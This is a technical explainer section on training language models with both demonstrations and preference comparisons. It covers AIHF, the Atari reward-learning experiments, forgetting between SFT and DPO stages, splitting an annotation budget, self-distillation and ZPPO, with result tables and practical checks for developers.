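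The gains were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT. Training used 208,000 dialogues from UltraChat and 61,100 comparisons from UltraFeedback. On the six leaderboard tests, DPO averaged 63.2, DPO plus SFT 64.3, DPO plus SPIN 64.5 and AIHF 64.8. AIHF also generated new responses during training and ran DPO on the best and worst of them, so some of its lead may come from those responses. DPO plus SFT worked best with the smallest of the three weights tried for the supervised loss, 0.0001.

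Fitting both datasets also improved the reward model, but only on reasoning. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, its reasoning accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Its accuracy hardly changed on safety and fell by about a point in both chat categories.

### Strong and weak demonstrators in Atari games

The effect of the demonstrator's skill is clearer in games, because the score measures that skill. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. A professional game tester supplied three to nine episodes of each game, which the agent first learned to imitate. An annotator then compared pairs of roughly 1.7-second clips of the agent's play, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. The agent learned from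 that reward while continuing to train on the demonstrations with a supervised loss. In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher score.

One version also paired each clip from the agent's first comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations, and labelled the demonstration as preferred. This added 1,000 constructed pairs to the 6,800 comparisons in the longest runs. All the rejected clips came from the agent before reinforcement learning began, so the labels didn't become less accurate as the agent improved. Labels can become less accurate this way in SPIN and DITTO.

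The table shows average scores in six of the games with all 6,800 comparisons.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

In the other three games, an agent rarely scores points by exploring at random. Comparisons alone produced no progress on two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, presumably because an annotator can't choose between clips in which nothing happens. With demonstrations and constructed pairs, the agent scored about 3,000 on Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 on Private Eye. A similar reason may explain why four emails worked better than 500 comparisons in Shaikh and colleagues' study.

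The constructed pairs improved performance in all three of these games. In Private Eye, adding comparisons without the constructed pairs made the agent perform worse than imitation alone. The pairs made no significant difference in most other games, and they hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

Demonstrations were harmful in Enduro, where the agent easily outplayed the demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the supervised loss during training. This raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent never came close to the demonstrator's level. A developer who expects the model to overtake its demonstrations has a reason to reduce their weight over time, but the model can lose what it learned from them if this happens too early.

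### Forgetting between stages

A model trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons can forget some of what it learned from the demonstrations. DPO and RLHF penalise moving away from the SFT model, but Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that this penalty can't prevent forgetting, because the comparisons follow a different distribution from the demonstrations. They measure success by the weighted sum $\lambda L_{\text{DPO}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{SFT}}$. They prove that for some datasets, sequential training stays a constant distance above the lowest possible value of this sum, however long each stage lasts. This holds for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem shows only that such datasets exist, not how often the problem occurs.

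Computing both losses at every step avoids the problem, but it increased training time by up to 58%. ALRIGHT uses less computation by choosing one loss at random for each step, taking DPO with probability $\lambda$. On average, each step follows the gradient of the weighted sum of the two losses, and after $T$ steps the distance from the minimum is at most of order $\log T/\sqrt T$. A variant called MAXRIGHT instead trains on whichever loss has the larger weighted gap from its own best value.

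They tested these methods on Llama-3-8B. The demonstrations were GPT-4's answers, and the comparisons were human judgments of dialogue responses. The table gives the range of results across three ways of balancing the two losses. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to one from the comparison dataset, and MMLU tests knowledge.

| Method | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
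| Sequential | 57–66% | 72.7–73.2% |
| Both losses at every step | 82–88% | 72.3–73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 86–88% | 72.7–75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 84–87% | 72.4–74.2% |

All three joint methods had much higher win rates, while the differences on MMLU were small and inconsistent. However, in both the theorem and the paper's experiments with a smaller model, DPO came before SFT, the reverse of the usual order.

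The order probably matters, because SFT seems to cause more forgetting than DPO. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, and measured how their other abilities changed. SFT lowered the average by 12.7% and DPO by less than 3%, even under matched training conditions. Running DPO after SFT restored some of the loss. For Llama models trained on legal data, it cut the drop in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

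Thede and colleagues measured drift from the original model, which is different from forgetting the first stage of training. They also counted shorter answers as a loss, though some users would welcome them. Still, their results suggest that a developer who trains in sequence should usually put SFT first.

Another possible remedy is to average the weights of the original and trained models, but in *CapTrack* this reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the gains from training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging models did not prevent forgetting in its tests.

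### Dividing an annotation budget

A developer who has not yet collected the data can choose how many demonstrations and how many comparisons to buy. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran more than 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using totals of 100 to 20,000 examples. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples for SFT, then the rest for DPO. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

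Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, it worked best to make a larger share of them comparisons, often about three quarters. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Leaving out SFT entirely hurt results, particularly in mathematics. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. When Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers, they found that the base model often gave no reasoning steps. DPO discourages large departures from its reference policy, which may be why training on 10,000 comparisons only partly corrected this. Using 1,000 of those 10,000 examples for SFT first largely fixed the problem.

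These results assume that a demonstration costs the same as a comparison. With GPT-4o as the annotator, a demonstration cost \$0.0023 and a comparison \$0.0011. Published estimates for human annotators are \$0.50 to \$1.00 for a demonstration and \$0.67 for a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their results for demonstration-to-comparison cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Under most of these ratios, spending mainly on comparisons after some initial SFT was still best. For a lawyer who needs half an hour to draft a reply and one minute to choose between two drafts, the ratio would be 30:1, which is outside the tested range and favours comparisons even more.

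The models in this study started without any instruction training. A developer who starts from a chat model already has most of the benefit of a first round of SFT, so the advice to reserve some of the budget for demonstrations may matter less. The advice to rely on SFT for small budgets may not apply to chat models, since DITTO beat SFT in a test with seven demonstrations and an instruction-tuned model.

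### When the two losses carry the same information

A preference stage can add little if its pairs only repeat what the demonstrations show. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, they used the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

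| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Each method was run only once, so these differences are too small to rank them. Small differences are expected because, with only two labels, the losses are nearly identical. If the correct label has probability $p$ and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the SFT loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ and the DPO loss, as Feng and Yang write it, is $-\log \sigma(\beta z)$. DPO therefore needed no warm start here, although it did need one for the mathematics in *Balancing the Budget*.

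The second task used human-written demonstrations. The model had to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines, and DPO treated Shakespeare's continuation as preferred over the model's. DPO raised chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences, by 0.19 with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from sonnets that SFT had not used. Using up to five rejected samples for each of those 65 sonnets brought no gain. Scores for the SFT model alone had a standard deviation of 0.28 across random seeds, so these results are not clear evidence that the constructed pairs helped.

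### Putting the demonstration in the prompt

A developer can also let the model read a demonstration during training without making it imitate the text. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees the prompt $x$ and a demonstration $d$, the student sees only the prompt, and training pulls the student towards the teacher. One version minimises a reverse KL on the student's own samples:

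$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\bar\theta}(y \mid x, d)}\right]$$

where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed copy of the model's parameters. This loss doesn't label the sample as worse than the demonstration. It discourages a sample only if reading the demonstration would have made the model less likely to write it.

Self-distillation can only pass on what the model picks up from its prompt. With Mistral 7B, few-shot prompting did much worse than DITTO, so a model like that would be a poor teacher for itself. A stronger model might do better, but it could also copy the demonstration from its prompt, and the student would then still be learning to imitate the demonstration.

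In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that self-distillation still makes a small model match a whole probability distribution, which it may lack the capacity to do. Their method, ZPPO, uses reinforcement learning and an external teacher instead. When a student gets a question wrong more than half the time, ZPPO adds a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong one from the student to the prompt, shuffled and without labels. The student then writes new answers and is rewarded for correct ones. A second type of prompt lists several of the student's wrong answers and identifies them as wrong.

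The first type of prompt contains the same two responses as a constructed pair, except that ZPPO has checked which one is right. Training raises the probability only of text the student generated, so it avoids DPO's difficulty with teacher responses to which the student assigns very low probability.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 students on questions about images, with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. These are average scores for the smallest student, with 0.8 billion parameters:

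| Training | 16 image benchmarks | 10 text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 25.2 |
| Distillation on the teacher's responses | 41.5 | 22.5 |
| Distillation on the student's responses | 42.3 | 23.2 |
| GRPO | 45.5 | 28.7 |
| ZPPO | 50.3 | 33.1 |

Both kinds of distillation lowered scores on the text benchmarks, which were unlike the training data, while ZPPO raised them. The gain on the image benchmarks was smaller for larger students, falling from 9.3 points for this student to 2.8 for one with 9 billion parameters. The main comparison didn't include self-distillation. Every question had an answer that a model could mark as right or wrong, so a developer working with emails or essays would first need a judge to assess their quality.

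### Checks before choosing a method

Developers should first check whether the demonstrations are better than what the model already writes. Raters can compare the two blind on about 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of at most five percentage points. If raters clearly prefer the demonstrations, imitating them is reasonable. If raters prefer them about half the time or less, the demonstrations are better suited to a short first stage of SFT, or to a supervised loss that fades out, and the comparisons should determine the reward.

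Before pooling the datasets, a developer can test whether they reflect the same preferences by fitting one reward model to the comparisons alone and another to both datasets, then checking which better predicts comparisons left out of training. In the example with 1,000 demonstrations, the joint reward model would rank B above A and correctly predict only 20% of those comparisons, while the model fitted to comparisons alone would predict 80%. The developer can use the same test to choose the weight $w$.

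With fewer than about 1,000 examples in total, it is usually better to collect demonstrations. With several thousand, most of the budget can go to comparisons, as long as enough demonstrations remain to teach the model the basic form of a good answer.

A shared reward model also requires repeated sampling from the policy. A developer who lacks the compute for that can alternate between SFT and DPO on fixed data, which takes little more compute than running them in sequence.

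If a program can check the answers, its results provide a better reward than either dataset, and demonstrations are most useful for initial training or as hints in the prompt. If only a human or automatic judge is available, it can compare each demonstration with a model sample. The constructed pairs then become collected comparisons, and the demonstration is no longer automatically treated as preferred.
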